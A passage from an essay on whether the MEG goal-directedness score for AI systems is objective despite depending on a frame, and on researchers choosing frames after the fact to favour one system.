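A system's MEG score is relative to a frame, but it can still be a matter of fact. A car's speed is relative too, since it depends on whether the reference point is the road or another car, but people who state the same reference point will agree on it. Researchers who state the same frame will likewise agree on a system's MEG score. They can also check the predictions behind it, for example by fitting β to half of the recorded moves and testing it on the rest. If two systems have scores under the same stated model, researchers can compare how well that model predicts each of them.

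Rajcic and Søgaard are open to this use. They do not consider the measures fundamentally misguided, but they ask researchers to state the assumptions prominently and apply the measures only in suitable settings. They would rather study how goal-directed behaviour emerges in realistic simulations, without attributing intentions to the systems. Someone would still have to choose the simulated environment and decide what to record. They concede that a simulation would have to anticipate how people will use AI agents to stay relevant.

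If we accept this reply, a score no longer supports the claim that one system is more goal-directed than another in general. Abel and colleagues suggest judging frames by how well they predict or explain behaviour, but they do not yet offer a rule for choosing among them, so a researcher who chooses the frame after seeing the results can pick one that favours either system. In the solver example, scoring the network without its search and the language model with its tool would be enough to put the language model ahead. Researchers should therefore publish the frame before collecting any moves, and report how the ranking changes under other reasonable frames.
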